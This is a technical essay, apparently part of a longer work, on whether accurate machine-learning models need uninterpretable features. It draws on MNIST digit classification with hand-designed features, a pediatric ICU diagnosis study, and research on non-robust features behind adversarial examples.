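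This is good evidence against assuming that visible weights help users catch mistakes. It doesn't show that transparency is harmful in general, because the participants weren't specialists who had studied the model beforehand. But other experiments have had similar results. A study of five explanation techniques found that few helped people predict what a model would do, and that the explanations participants rated highly were not especially useful. Haufe and colleagues cite further studies in which explanations didn't improve how well people and models performed together, including one where people tended to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

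The results probably differ from the pneumonia study's because the task was different. The pneumonia researchers could compare a single curve with what doctors already knew about asthma, and they had time to ask why the two disagreed. A participant looking at an unusual apartment had to notice that it was unusual, work out which weight was wrong for it and estimate the size of the error. Someone can know that each extra bathroom adds a fixed amount to the price without realizing that the formula will fail for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

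## Hand-designed features for handwritten digits

The weights in the apartment study applied to features that participants already understood, such as bathrooms. A digit classifier can have weights like that only if someone first designs features that describe a digit. Two features are enough for an easy pair of digits. Abu-Mostafa, Magdon-Ismail and Lin's textbook *Learning From Data* separates 1s from 5s by average intensity and symmetry. A 5 usually takes more ink than a 1, and a 1 looks more like its mirror image than a 5 does.

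Intensity is the average darkness of the pixels. For symmetry, a program flips the image, compares each pixel with the one now in its place, and averages the sizes of the differences. That average measures asymmetry, so symmetry is the same number with a minus sign. On a tiny grid of three by five pixels, the two digits might look like this:

```
 1        5
.#.      ###
.#.      #..
.#.      ###
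.#.      ..#
.#.      ###
```

The 1 has 5 dark pixels out of 15, an intensity of 0.33. Flipping it from left to right changes nothing, so its asymmetry is 0. The 5 has 11 dark pixels, an intensity of 0.73, and flipping it changes four pixels, an asymmetry of 0.27. A linear classifier could use the following formula and predict a 5 whenever the total is above zero:

score = intensity + asymmetry − 0.6

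The 5 scores 0.40 and the 1 scores −0.27. Every part of this model has a plain meaning, and a person can predict where it will fail, for instance on a 1 drawn with a very thick pen.

The same two features work poorly for other pairs of digits. On this grid, a 2 is the mirror image of the 5, so the two have the same intensity and asymmetry, and no choice of weights can separate them. A 0 and an 8 are both perfectly symmetric and differ by a single dark pixel.

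### A tree of named features and a tree of pixels

One researcher tried named features on all ten digits in an informal experiment with decision trees. The first tree could use five features: the average brightness of the image, the average brightness of the digit's outline (found by an edge detector), the number of corners in the outline, and the digit's width and height. A tree three questions deep classified only 33% of the training images correctly, and a tree ten questions deep classified about 50% correctly. When the researcher instead trained a tree on the image's 784 grey values, three questions were enough to classify 50% of both the training and test images correctly.

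A person can follow the first tree's splits. At the top, it predicts a 1 if the digit is less than 7.5 pixels wide, which makes sense because a 1 is usually the thinnest digit. Near the bottom, it uses the number of corners to separate 7s from 4s, which have more corners.

In the second tree, each node tests whether one pixel is darker than some threshold. The researcher could see no reason why training had chosen those pixels. One can guess at some of the reasons, since a pixel near the middle would help to pick out the 0s, but one has to guess again at every node, and lower in the tree each guess concerns only the images that reach that node.

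There may be no reason meaningful to a person why a decision tree uses one pixel rather than another. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes three classifiers trained on a sample of 25,000 MNIST images. The most useful pixels differed among the three. In two of them, a convolutional network and XGBoost (which adds up the results of many decision trees), importance was spread almost evenly over the pixels. If hundreds of pixels are about equally useful, the one a tree uses will be better than the others by only a small margin, and a slightly different sample of images could easily produce a different tree.

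Yet the pixels' contributions did form a pattern for XGBoost when taken together. Each image has a list of SHAP contributions, one per pixel, and these lists fell into groups by digit. They even separated 8s from 3s and 5s, and 7s from 4s and 9s, which the raw grey values had not. The lists for the convolutional network grouped poorly. The paper's explanation is that such a network detects strokes wherever they occur, and the same stroke covers different pixels in different images.

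### What the comparison leaves open

With the same number of questions, the unreadable tree was much more accurate than the readable one. But several aspects of the experiment make the loss of accuracy from interpretability look larger than it needs to be.

A tree three questions deep has at most eight leaves, so it can predict at most eight of the ten digits. Since the digits are about equally common, neither of the three-question trees could get much more than 80% right, whatever its features. The ten-question tree can have up to 1,024 leaves, so this limit doesn't apply to it, and its 50% accuracy is better evidence that the five features were weak. That accuracy was also measured on training images, where models usually do better than on new ones.

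Height was probably almost useless, since MNIST's scaling should leave most digits about 20 pixels high. This is an inference from the scaling rule, and the researcher did not measure it. If it is right, the tree had four useful features instead of five. The scaling also means that width effectively measures a digit's proportions. For a digit 20 pixels high, a width below 7.5 pixels means that it is less than three-eighths as wide as it is tall.

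Slant spoils this feature. Take a 1 that is a plain bar, 20 pixels high and two pixels wide. If it leans by an angle θ, its width becomes

2 + 20 × tan θ

which passes 7.5 at about 15 degrees. Plenty of people write with more slant than that, and the tree's first question would miss their 1s.

The two brightness features overlap as well. The amount of ink in a stroke is roughly its length times its thickness, while the length of its outline is roughly twice the stroke's length, whatever the pen. Dividing the amount of ink by the outline's length would give a fair estimate of the pen's thickness, which is irrelevant to identifying the digit. But a decision tree can't divide; it can only compare one feature at a time with a threshold, so it has no direct way to remove the effect of a thick pen. A designer who thought of this could have supplied the stroke's length as a feature.

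The larger gap is in what the list omits. People who describe digits in words tend to mention loops, the ends of strokes and the places where strokes cross, and none of the five features measures any of these. Suppose a program could measure them perfectly, and suppose that everyone wrote neatly and left the top of their 4s open. Then three questions would go a long way:

- Does the ink enclose any white area? If so, the digit is 0, 6, 8 or 9.
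- For those four, does any stroke have a free end? A 6 and a 9 have one, and a 0 and an 8 have none.
- A third question finishes the job. For the 6 and the 9, it is whether the loop is in the lower half, and for the 0 and the 8, whether there are two loops.

On the other branch, the width test picks out the 1s, and one more question can identify two of the remaining five digits. In total, the tree can identify seven of the ten digits, or about 70%, using only questions that are easy to understand.

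Real handwriting would lower this figure, perhaps by a lot, because many people close their 4s, some put a loop at the foot of a 2, and a 0 may have a gap. The calculation still shows that the 33% depends a good deal on the choice of features, but not that a readable tree would beat the pixel tree. The researcher tried one list of five features, with one kind of model, to illustrate a point. Decades of work on digit recognition produced much better lists.

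### Straightening the digits

The cheapest improvement is to remove the slant before doing anything else. LeCun and colleagues describe how they did this, under the name of deslanting (others call it deskewing). Their program works out the direction in which the ink is most spread out, then slides the rows of the image sideways until that direction is vertical. If x is the column and y the row of a dark pixel, the required slide per row is

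α = Cov(x, y) / Var(y)

and each row moves by α times its distance from the middle row. Sliding the rows by this amount makes the covariance between column and row zero, which is another way of saying that the digit no longer leans. If a 1 drifts by 0.3 pixels per row, its top row, ten rows above the middle, moves by three pixels. Its width shrinks from eight pixels to two, and it would pass the width test again.

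All three kinds of model that LeCun and colleagues tested on both versions of the images made fewer errors on the straightened ones.

| Classifier | Error, regular images | Error, straightened images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12.0% | 8.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Network with 300 hidden units | 4.7% | 1.6% |

They also cropped the straightened images to 20 by 20 pixels, so part of the gain may come from the cropping. The crop reduced the linear classifier from 7,850 parameters to 4,010, so the more accurate model was also smaller.

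The model is no harder to explain than before. Its features are still grey values, as meaningful as they were, and the program removes only the digit's slant, which is a familiar property. Anyone who keeps α can slide the rows back. Accuracy improved a lot here while the features stayed equally meaningful, so gaining accuracy doesn't always require less meaningful features.

The other steps in this family are equally easy to describe. On the database's web page, LeCun and colleagues list nearest-neighbour results by Kenneth Wilder. With one distance measure, the error rate was 2.83% on unprocessed images. Straightening the digits, removing specks and blurring slightly brought it to 1.73%. Allowing the images to shift by one pixel before the comparison gave 1.33%, and allowing two pixels gave 1.22%. Another classifier in the 1998 comparison had an error rate of 1.1%, using a distance that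 barely changes when a digit is moved, scaled, squeezed, slanted, rotated or drawn with a thicker line. A reader can see why this classifier labelled an image a 4 by looking at the stored 4s the image resembled and the short list of differences that the distance ignores.

Another way to put the same knowledge into a model is to leave the features alone and add distorted copies of the training images. When LeCun and colleagues tried this with the network with 300 hidden units, the error rate fell from 4.7% to 3.6%, a much smaller improvement than straightening gave. For LeNet-5, adding 540,000 distorted images to the original 60,000 lowered the error rate from 0.95% to 0.8%.

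### Features that compute more and mean less

Principal components are at the other extreme. LeCun and colleagues described each image by its first 40 components, which are weighted sums of its pixels. They gave the products of all pairs of components to a linear classifier with 821 inputs, which had an error rate of 3.3%.

With ten digits, that classifier has 8,210 weights, only slightly more than the 7,850 parameters of the plain linear classifier, which had an error rate of 12%. The improvement must come mostly from the products, because any linear classifier on the components alone is equivalent to one on the pixels. Using the components kept the number of products down, since 784 pixels would have produced 307,720 of them.

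The features that produced this gain are harder to interpret. One can display a component as an image, and the first few may show something recognisable. But a weight on the product of components 7 and 23 does not describe anything a person would look for in a digit.

Haar features are simpler. Each one subtracts the total darkness of one rectangle in the image from that of a neighbouring rectangle. If the upper rectangle lies on the bar of a 7 and the lower one on the white space beneath, the difference is large. A person can describe this feature as measuring whether "there is more ink here than just below". The trouble is that an image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 159,000 ways to place two equal rectangles side by side or one above the other, and training selects whichever features lower the error.

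Gradient histograms count edges by direction. For each pixel, a program compares the neighbours on the left and right, and those above and below:

gₓ = right − left, and gᵧ = below − above

Together these two numbers give the sharpness and direction of the change in darkness at that point. The program divides the image into small cells, sorts the directions into a few ranges and, for each cell, adds up the sharpness in each range. With cells of four by four pixels and nine ranges of direction, an MNIST image becomes 49 × 9 = 441 numbers. One of them might measure how much nearly vertical edge there is in the upper left corner, which is fairly close to how a person would describe a stroke.

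A shape context describes where the rest of a digit's outline lies relative to one point on it. The program picks perhaps a hundred points along the outline and, for each one, counts how many of the others fall into each of several zones defined by distance and direction. At the bottom tip of a 7, nearly all the other points are above, while at the left end of its bar nearly all are to the right or below. To compare two digits, the program pairs points with similar counts and measures how well they match. The individual counts are dull to read, but the pairing is easy to display by drawing lines between matched points, such as the tips of two 7s.

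Scattering coefficients are a clear counterexample to the assumption, which Zytek and colleagues found in several papers, that features designed by people are interpretable by definition. To compute them, a program filters the image with small wave patterns of fixed sizes and directions, discards the signs of the results, repeats both steps with other wave patterns, and averages over a neighbourhood. None of this is learned in training, and mathematicians can prove that the averages change little when a digit moves or bends slightly. After the first round of filtering, the numbers resemble gradient histograms. After the second, a coefficient measures something like how the amount of fine vertical detail varies from side to side on a coarser scale. This description is accurate, but hardly any reader could check it against a picture of a 3.

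Topological features come closest to capturing the loops that the five-feature tree lacked. Counting holes directly is unreliable because a one-pixel gap in a 0 removes its only hole. Researchers avoid this problem by growing the image in stages and recording when each hole appears and when it fills up. If the ink thickens by one pixel at a time, the gap in the 0 closes at the first step, and the hole then lasts for many more steps. A speck of white inside a thick stroke disappears almost at once. How long a hole lasts therefore indicates whether it is a real loop.

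The same method can locate a loop. If a program reveals the digit row by row from the top, the loop of a 9 is complete about halfway down and that of a 6 only near the bottom. Garin and Tauzin (2019) applied a wide range of such features to MNIST. They reported accuracy similar to that of the grey values with about a fifth as many features, and they interpreted the most important features intuitively. A feature such as "the row at which the loop closes" needs some explanation, but a reader can then check it on any digit with a ruler.

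### Error rates on MNIST

The table below gives some of the results obtained with these features. It is a historical record rather than a ranking of current methods, because the figures come from different years and researchers have had little reason to tune hand-designed features for MNIST since then. LeCun and colleagues list every result on the database's page except the one for the convolutional network in the last row.

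| Features | Classifier | Year | Error | Can a person say what one feature means? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Linear | 1998 | 12.0% | Only as darkness at a position |
| Pixels | Boosted stumps | 2009 | 7.7% | Only as darkness at a position |
| Pixels, possibly straightened | Pairwise linear | 1998 | 7.6% | Only as darkness at a position |
| 40 principal components | Quadratic | 1998 | 3.3% | No |
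| Haar features | Boosted stumps | 2009 | 1.02% | Yes |
| Haar features | Products of stumps | 2009 | 0.87% | Yes, but the products are harder |
| Shape contexts | Nearest neighbours | 2002 | 0.63% | Roughly |
| Pixels, with flexible matching | Nearest neighbours | 2007 | 0.52% | The match can be displayed |
| Learned from pixels | Single convolutional network | 2016 | 0.25% | Not without further study |

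The pairwise classifier has 45 linear formulas, one for each pair of digits, and adds up their outputs. Its entry is marked "possibly" because the sources conflict. The database's page lists the 7.6% error rate under deskewing, but LeCun and colleagues' 1998 paper reports it for the regular test set. If the paper is right, the whole improvement from 12% to 7.6% comes from using 45 formulas instead of ten.

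The rows for boosted stumps are the most useful for judging designed features because the type of classifier is the same and only the input differs. A stump is a decision tree with a single question. Boosting trains many stumps in turn, each concentrating on the images that earlier ones got wrong, and adds up their weighted votes. Because each stump looks at one feature and the votes are added, the result is a kind of generalized additive model, and one could plot a curve for each feature. Switching from pixels to designed Haar features kept this form and cut the error rate from 7.7% to 1.02%.

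Here the designed features beat the pixels by a wide margin, whereas in the two small trees the pixels beat the named features. But while the five-feature tree fits on an index card, a boosted model may use so many Haar features that nobody could hold them all in mind, even though each one has a meaning.

Multiplying the outputs of three decision stumps lowered the error rate on pixels from 7.7% to 1.26%. Each product depends on a combination of pixels, so the drop shows that much of the evidence lies in combinations. A Haar feature is already a combination of pixels chosen by people, which would explain why products added so little to stumps that used Haar features.

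The differences near the bottom of the table are less reliable than they look. LeCun and colleagues put the uncertainty of their error rates at about 0.1 percentage points, while 0.87% and 0.8% differ by only 0.07 points, or seven of the 10,000 test images. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (2026) reports that the best published accuracy is now 99.91%, or nine errors, from a combination of several convolutional networks, and that people are estimated to get about 20 wrong. At least four of MNIST's labels are incorrect.

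Comparing rows from different years also confuses the effect of the features with the effect of better training. A linear classifier on pixels had an error rate of 12% in 1998. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) reports 7.5% for a baseline model of the same form, trained with ordinary modern methods. The error rate fell by a larger proportion for networks with one hidden layer, from 4.5% with 1,000 hidden units in 1998 to 1.6% with 800 units and no straightening in 2003. The 300-unit network had reached 1.6% only with straightened digits, so later training methods achieved some of what the designed step had done.

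The 1998 comparison also provides little evidence about how well the older feature extractors performed, apart from its results for straightened digits and principal components. LeCun and colleagues were arguing that recognition systems should rely more on learning and less on design, and they restricted the comparison to methods that work directly on the scaled images. They remark that a realistic nearest-neighbour system would use designed features instead of pixels.

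### A hand-drawn layer inside LeNet-5

LeNet-5 itself contained features that people had designed, though at the output end. The last layer before the prediction has 84 units. LeCun and colleagues chose that number because they had drawn a stylised picture of every character on a grid of 7 by 12 squares, with +1 for ink and −1 for background. Each unit corresponds to one square. For a given digit, the network computes how far the 84 activations are from that digit's drawing:

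distance = (x₁ − w₁)² + (x₂ − w₂)² + … + (x₈₄ − w₈₄)²

Here the x's are the activations and the w's are the hand-drawn values, which stayed fixed at least at the start of training. The network predicts the digit with the smallest distance. It therefore learns to turn a messy handwritten 7 into a neat printed one. A person could view the 84 activations as a small picture and see which squares are wrong.

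They designed the layer this way to help read strings of any printable characters, not to make it interpretable, and they note that it helps little with single digits. A capital O looks like a zero, so their drawings are nearly the same, and an ambiguous shape gets a similar score for both. A later program can then choose between them based on which words or amounts are likely. The design gave each unit in this layer a meaning without any obvious loss of accuracy, but the layers beneath it remained as hard to explain as before.

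### Semantic features

More recent work has tried to build a whole digit network out of parts that people can explain. Satkiewicz (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for White Box Neural Networks*, takes as his starting point the fact that moving a digit by one pixel changes many inputs but nothing that matters. He defines a "semantic feature" as a base pattern f, a set P of small allowed changes (which he calls poses) and a rule L for applying a change to the pattern. The strength of the feature in an image is the best match over all poses:

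match = the largest value, over all p in P, of (image · L(p)(f))

The dot means multiplying the two pixel by pixel and summing the results. The network's designer decides which kinds of change are harmless, such as small shifts and rotations. Training then finds the pattern and the range of poses, so the features are partly designed and partly learned.

Satkiewicz tested the idea on MNIST's 3s and 5s, a pair that classifiers often confuse. His network has four layers.

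The first sorts each pixel into "off", "on" or "undecided". Training set the boundaries at 0.365 and 0.556 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The second tests whether each pixel lies on a bright line or is only a stray mark. It compares the five-by-five patch around the pixel with two small patterns in 32 rotations.

The third layer detects eight shapes. Each is a 20-by-20-pixel image with 32 slightly shifted, stretched or rotated versions. Four of the shapes turned out to indicate a 3 and the other four a 5.

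The last layer combines the eight matches. Its score for a 3 is

1.07 × (best match among the four 3-shapes) − 0.78m₅ − 0.71m₆ − 0.80m₇ − 0.81m₈

where m₅ to m₈ are the matches with the four 5-shapes. In words, an image is a 3 if it contains any one of the first four shapes and none of the others. The formula for a 5 is the same the other way round, with weights of similar size.

Of the network's roughly 4,800 parameters, 3,200 store pictures of the eight shapes and 1,536 store the shapes' 256 poses, at six numbers per pose. The network reached about 99.5% accuracy.

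Satkiewicz cared more about a harder test, in which a program searches for changes to an image that will fool the network. When the program could alter every pixel by up to 0.3, the network still classified about 92% of the images correctly. He had not trained it on such images, but he had added random noise during training, and that noise accounted for about 62 percentage points of the accuracy.

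Because the parts have meanings, he could use them to diagnose errors. Attacks easily fooled the shape layer when it worked directly on the pixels. Its mismatches showed that many moderate changes in brightness were adding up to a false match, so he placed the first two layers in front of it. The first of these raised accuracy under attack from zero to about 86%, and the second added another six points. The remaining errors are also easy to understand. In one, the network mistook the middle of a 3 for the top of a 5. In another, the first two layers erased the thin top of a 3, leaving an ambiguous figure.

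That is better evidence of a working explanation than most interpretability papers offer, because it led to a repair. The evidence that the shapes are meaningful is weaker. Satkiewicz writes that it is hard to imagine more meaningful features, but he didn't ask other people to name them or to predict the network's answers from them. He also found that two shapes did almost as well as eight. With patches as large as the digit, two shapes may just be one flexible picture of a 3 and one of a 5. Such pictures are easy to recognise but don't break the digit down into strokes.

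For all ten digits, Satkiewicz used 50 smaller shapes of 14 by 14 pixels and replaced the last layer with an ordinary linear one. This network has about 20,000 parameters and an accuracy of about 98%, or about 80% under attack. Its error rate of about 2% is far lower than a linear classifier's but about eight times that of the best single convolutional network. Only a few shapes have a large positive weight for any one digit, and adding those shapes up produces a picture that resembles the digit. Satkiewicz acknowledges that the method needs someone to define which changes are harmless, which may be difficult for richer images. He describes his first results on colour photographs as promising but in need of careful engineering.

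### Newer classifiers that work on pixels

Two proposals from 2025 keep the raw pixels and try to make the rest of the model readable. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* scores each digit by the distance between the image and that digit's list of weights, instead of by a weighted sum. LeNet-5 used distances in a similar way, but its codes were drawn by hand, while these weights are set by training. In a test with a single-layer model, the weights for each digit came to look like an image of that digit, and most weights near the border were almost exactly zero. Accuracy was 92.49%, compared with 92.50% for ordinary training.

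Each weight in this model can be read as roughly how dark the pixel is in a typical example of the digit. Ordinary weights can't be read this way, because a strong one may only correct for other pixels. The method therefore made the parameters easier to explain with almost no loss of accuracy. It did not improve the inputs, however, and a model that compares images with one typical picture per digit still gets about one in 13 wrong.

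Snyder, Gallagher and Kovalerchuk (2025), in *Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks*, use rules instead of weights. A hyperblock is a list of ranges, one for each feature that matters, and an example belongs to the block if all of its values fall within them:

m₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ M₁ and m₂ ≤ x₂ ≤ M₂ and so on

The training program starts with small blocks that contain examples of only one class. It merges two blocks of the same class whenever the merged block would still contain no example of another class. It then drops every range it can remove without letting in an example of another class. It also drops blocks that add little to the others.

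For telling 2s from 7s, this left an average of 44 blocks with 749 ranges in all, and accuracy was 98.87%. For all ten digits, the model still had 2,534 blocks and 1.43 million ranges, or about 560 per block. Those blocks covered only 70% of the test images. A nearest-neighbour method, which counts how many pixels have similar values in two images, classified the other 30%. Overall accuracy was 94.4%, slightly below the 95% that plain nearest neighbours had reached in 1998.

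Snyder and colleagues argue that one could study a convolutional network's weights for days without understanding its logic. Each decision of their own model can be traced, as they say, but the trace consists of hundreds of statements such as "the pixel in row 15, column 9 is between 0.2 and 0.9", and none of these is a reason to call an image a 7.

The same program produced a very different result on a medical dataset of 683 tissue samples, each with nine measurements, such as the thickness of a clump of cells. It used about ten blocks and 28 ranges and was 96.6% accurate. The largest block for benign samples covered 93% of them with four ranges. A pathologist could read those four ranges in a few seconds and judge whether they are plausible.

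## Whether accurate models need opaque representations

Snyder and colleagues' program found short, readable rules in nine measurements of a tissue sample, but on handwritten digits it needed more than a million ranges of pixel values. Many people think something like this is unavoidable, because the most accurate models of images have to use features that people can't interpret. The argument has three premises:

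- A simple rule does only as well as its representation allows.
- Training rewards prediction alone, so a model will use any pattern that predicts the answer, whether or not people can make sense of it.
- For images and similar data, people can't state the features they use themselves, so the features they design leave information out.

If these premises are true, the most accurate model will tend to have an opaque representation. The premise about unstated features concerns raw signals, such as images and sound, where a single value means little. The argument is weaker for tables, because somebody has already chosen and named each column.

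### How much a simple rule depends on its inputs

The four-pixel task described earlier is an extreme case. No linear classifier can separate the horizontal lines from the diagonal ones using the four pixel values. But with an added feature m, which is 1 when the top two pixels match and 0 otherwise, the formula m − 0.5 classifies every image correctly. The rule is as simple as before, so the improvement comes entirely from the new feature.

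A network without hidden layers amounts to one rigid template of each digit's whole shape, and it chooses the digit whose template overlaps most with the ink. Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky argue in their lecture slides, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, that handwriting varies in ways much too complicated for such templates, so a model has to learn the features that digits are composed of.

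Lipton argued, controversially, that linear models can often match deep networks only with heavily engineered features, which make the models lose decomposability, whereas deep networks can work on meaningful inputs. He concluded that choosing between the two often means giving up either decomposability or algorithmic transparency. His evidence was a medical study he had done with two colleagues.

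### Diagnosing children in intensive care

*Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016) used the records of 10,401 stays in the intensive care unit of Children's Hospital Los Angeles. The records contained 13 variables, such as heart rate, blood glucose and body temperature, which the researchers averaged within each hour. The task was to predict which of 128 diagnoses a child had, and the average child had about two.

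They compared logistic regression with two neural networks. One was an ordinary network with three hidden layers of 500 units. The other was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads the hours in order and carries a memory from each hour to the next. Each of its memory cells repeats this step:

new memory = f × old memory + i × candidate

The candidate is a possible addition to the memory, f sets how much of the old memory to keep, and i sets how much of the candidate to add. All three depend on the current hour's values and the previous hour's outputs from every cell in the layer.

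The LSTM took the hourly values as they were. The other two models need a fixed number of inputs, so the researchers prepared two versions of the data for them. The raw version's 936 inputs were the hourly values from three 12-hour stretches at the beginning, middle and end of the stay, and a marker for each value that showed whether staff had recorded it or the software had filled it in.

The designed version replaced the hourly values with summaries. Twelve summaries, including the maximum, the median and the slope of a fitted line, described each variable's values, and eight described when staff had measured it. The researchers computed all 20 for each of the 13 variables, over the whole stay and over three parts of it, which gives 4 × 20 × 13 = 1,040 features.

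The table shows the best area under the ROC curve (AUC) for each combination. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct pairing of child and diagnosis scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Predictions based only on how common each diagnosis is have an AUC of 0.713.

| Model | Hourly values | Designed features |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.824 | 0.847 |
| Network with three hidden layers | 0.842 | 0.867 |
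| LSTM | 0.873 | Not tested |

The designed features closed a little under half of the gap between logistic regression and the LSTM. If each model suggested ten diagnoses per child, about 1.05 would be correct for logistic regression on hourly values, 1.17 for logistic regression on designed features and 1.22 for the LSTM. The highest possible average is about 2.2.

The linear model improved but still performed worse than the LSTM. The ordinary network with designed features came much closer, but it is an opaque model with hand-made inputs, so it doesn't help anyone who wants a readable model. Lipton later wrote that linear models could approach the LSTM's performance only at the cost of decomposability, which overstates how well the linear model did.

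The hourly version of logistic regression used at most 36 hours of each stay, while the LSTM and the designed summaries covered the whole stay. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra hours rather than from the way the features describe them.

Missing values are one place where the linear model's limits are easy to see. Suppose that heart rate, scaled to run from 0 to 1, has a weight of 2, and the marker for a missing heart rate has a weight of 1. If the software enters a zero for the missing value, the two terms add up to

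2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

The linear model treats every missing heart rate as if it were a recorded value of 0.5, whoever the patient is. Lipton and colleagues point out that a recurrent network could infer from the context that one patient's heart rate is missing because of a walk and another's because of an emergency. They designed some of their features to give the linear model part of this ability.

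### What the designed features cost

The linear model may still be decomposable with those features, despite what Lipton suggests. Any nurse understands "the highest heart rate in the last 12 hours", for example. Lipton and colleagues tried to use simple, intuitive features, and they mostly succeeded.

An exception is the standard deviation of the missing-value marker. If a variable is missing in a share m of the hours, this feature equals

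√(m × (1 − m))

which is 0.3 when the variable is missing 10% of the time and also when it is missing 90% of the time. A doctor who sees a positive weight on it can't tell whether the model associates the disease with frequent measurement or with rare measurement.

The weights are harder to interpret than the features. The mean, median and maximum of the same heart rate over overlapping periods are bound to be strongly correlated, so a weight on one may merely correct for another, as the weight on a suppressor variable does. There are also 133,120 weights to examine, 1,040 for each of 128 diagnoses.

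But the hourly version was hardly better. It had 936 weights per diagnosis, on inputs such as the heart rate in the fifth hour of the middle stretch. Like a pixel, that input is clearly defined but provides almost no information about the answer by itself, so the linear model had little decomposability to begin with.

The LSTM did not preserve decomposability either, since a network of this size has roughly 230,000 parameters and 256 memory cells that nobody has named. Doctors can still recognise its inputs, which allows explanations after the fact in terms of heart rates and temperatures. This is useful, but it's much less than decomposability.

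### Patterns that predict without making sense

The clinical study also illustrates how a trained model can use any signal that helps it predict. In one test, Lipton and colleagues gave the LSTM only the missing-value markers, which show which measurements staff took and when, but not the results. Its AUC was 0.841, higher than that of logistic regression with the hourly values. For children on dialysis with end-stage kidney disease, the AUC was 0.90 with the markers alone and 0.85 with the measurements alone, although the test set can have contained only about 25 such children.

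A doctor would understand this pattern, since doctors order tests when they suspect something. But relying on it is risky. If a hospital used the model, its staff might order different tests, and the pattern would change, as the asthma effect in the pneumonia data would have.

The argument about opaque representations depends more on whether models also use patterns that people can't understand. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for such patterns in photographs. They started with adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. They proposed that the classifiers were responding to real patterns in the data, although many researchers had regarded these errors as aberrations.

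Their definitions are for two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and for features scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

usefulness = average of y × f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) that any permitted change δ can produce

Here f(x) is the feature's value for image x, and the permitted changes are those too small to notice. Suppose a feature for the shape of an animal's ears has a usefulness of 0.8, and no permitted change can lower it by more than 0.1. Its robust usefulness is then at least 0.7. Suppose a faint texture has a usefulness of 0.3, but a permitted change can lower it by 0.5, to −0.2. After that change, the texture points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues would call the ear shape a robust feature and the texture a non-robust one. Ordinary training uses both because both help on unaltered images.

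### Photographs with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues built a training set to test whether non-robust features predict anything. They altered the pixels of each photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class, chosen at random, and then labelled the photograph with that class. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". To a person, the finished set looked like ordinary pictures with random labels.

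They trained a new classifier on this collection, and it achieved good accuracy on ordinary, unaltered photographs. Since nothing visible in the training pictures correlated with the labels, the classifier could only have learned to recognize cats from alterations that people can't see. Normal photographs of cats must contain the same patterns, since the classifier recognized those too.

They also tried the reverse, starting with a classifier trained to withstand small alterations. They recorded its last-layer activations for each photograph, then changed an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations. The new image contained mainly the features that the robust classifier used. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on these images was accurate and also fairly hard to fool. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a standard classifier's activations, the resulting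 classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance to attack. Both results held when the new classifier had a different architecture, so the images didn't simply encode one network's weights.

Patterns that people can't see can also improve accuracy. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), removing these non-robust features from the training data made networks less vulnerable to adversarial examples but also less accurate on natural images. This is the strongest support for the argument, because a developer who insists on features that people can see would end up with a less accurate model.

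### How meaningless the patterns are

A feature can be brittle and still be comprehensible, although Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". The number of loops in a digit is easy to understand, but a small gap in a stroke can change it. A feature can also be robust without meaning anything to people. The average darkness of 400 randomly chosen pixels barely changes when each pixel changes a little, but it has no name and no obvious use as a reason.

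Later papers disagree about how meaningless the patterns in photographs are to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes these features as always noise-like and meaningless to people, and robust features as tending to have distinguishable edges and sensible combinations of colour. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of the noise-like features are more interpretable than they look. On its account, some respond to small details that seem meaningless alone but belong to larger patterns that people recognise, as a patch of fur texture belongs to an animal. Others respond to artifacts of the dataset unrelated to anything a person would look for.

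The artifacts may still have an explanation, as with MNIST's centring, but only for people who know how the dataset was prepared.

Some evidence suggests that people can sense these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* reports an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and chose the label they thought a computer would assign. For most of the images, they picked the computer's label at a rate well above chance. But decomposability requires people to be able to say what the pattern is, which is far harder than picking a label from a short list.

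### Rewarding something besides prediction

Training usually rewards only prediction, but developers can change this. To make a classifier robust, they can replace the loss on each image with the largest loss that any permitted change to the image could cause. Relying on a non-robust feature then no longer helps reduce the loss, because in the worst case the feature indicates the wrong class.

Developers can also reward agreement with what experts already know:

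loss = prediction error + λ × disagreement with expert knowledge

Zijun Zhang tried this with networks that analyse genetic sequences, which are raw signals. With λ between 0.001 and 1, the networks were about as accurate as before and much easier to interpret. Smaller values made them less interpretable, and values above 1 made them less accurate, so there was a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy only above 1. The range without a trade-off would probably be narrower where experts know less about the signal.

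Ilyas and colleagues concluded from their results that explanations can't be both faithful to a model and meaningful to people unless developers take this into account in training. They argued that some methods make explanations of a finished model look more sensible by filtering out apparent noise, but that the explanation is wrong if the model relies on what was removed.

### Saying what makes a 2

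Lecture slides by Hinton and colleagues contain a famous illustration of the premise about unstated features. One slide shows handwritten digits under the heading "It is very hard to say what makes a 2". Everyone can recognise a 2, but nobody can write down a rule that covers all of them. The slides explain that we don't know what program to write for such tasks because we don't know how our brains do them, and that even if we did know, the program might be horribly complicated.

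Jessica Hullman's blog post on interpretable models mentions a similar remark from a 2018 video by Geoffrey Hinton. She quotes a colleague who traces the idea back to work by Herbert Simon from 1980. A reader, citing that work, comments below the post that people describe their own thinking inaccurately when asked about information they never consciously attended to, because they have to infer the answer instead of remembering it. Someone who says they recognise a 6 by its loop may be giving a plausible explanation of this kind, and a feature designer who trusts it could miss the cues that person mainly relies on.

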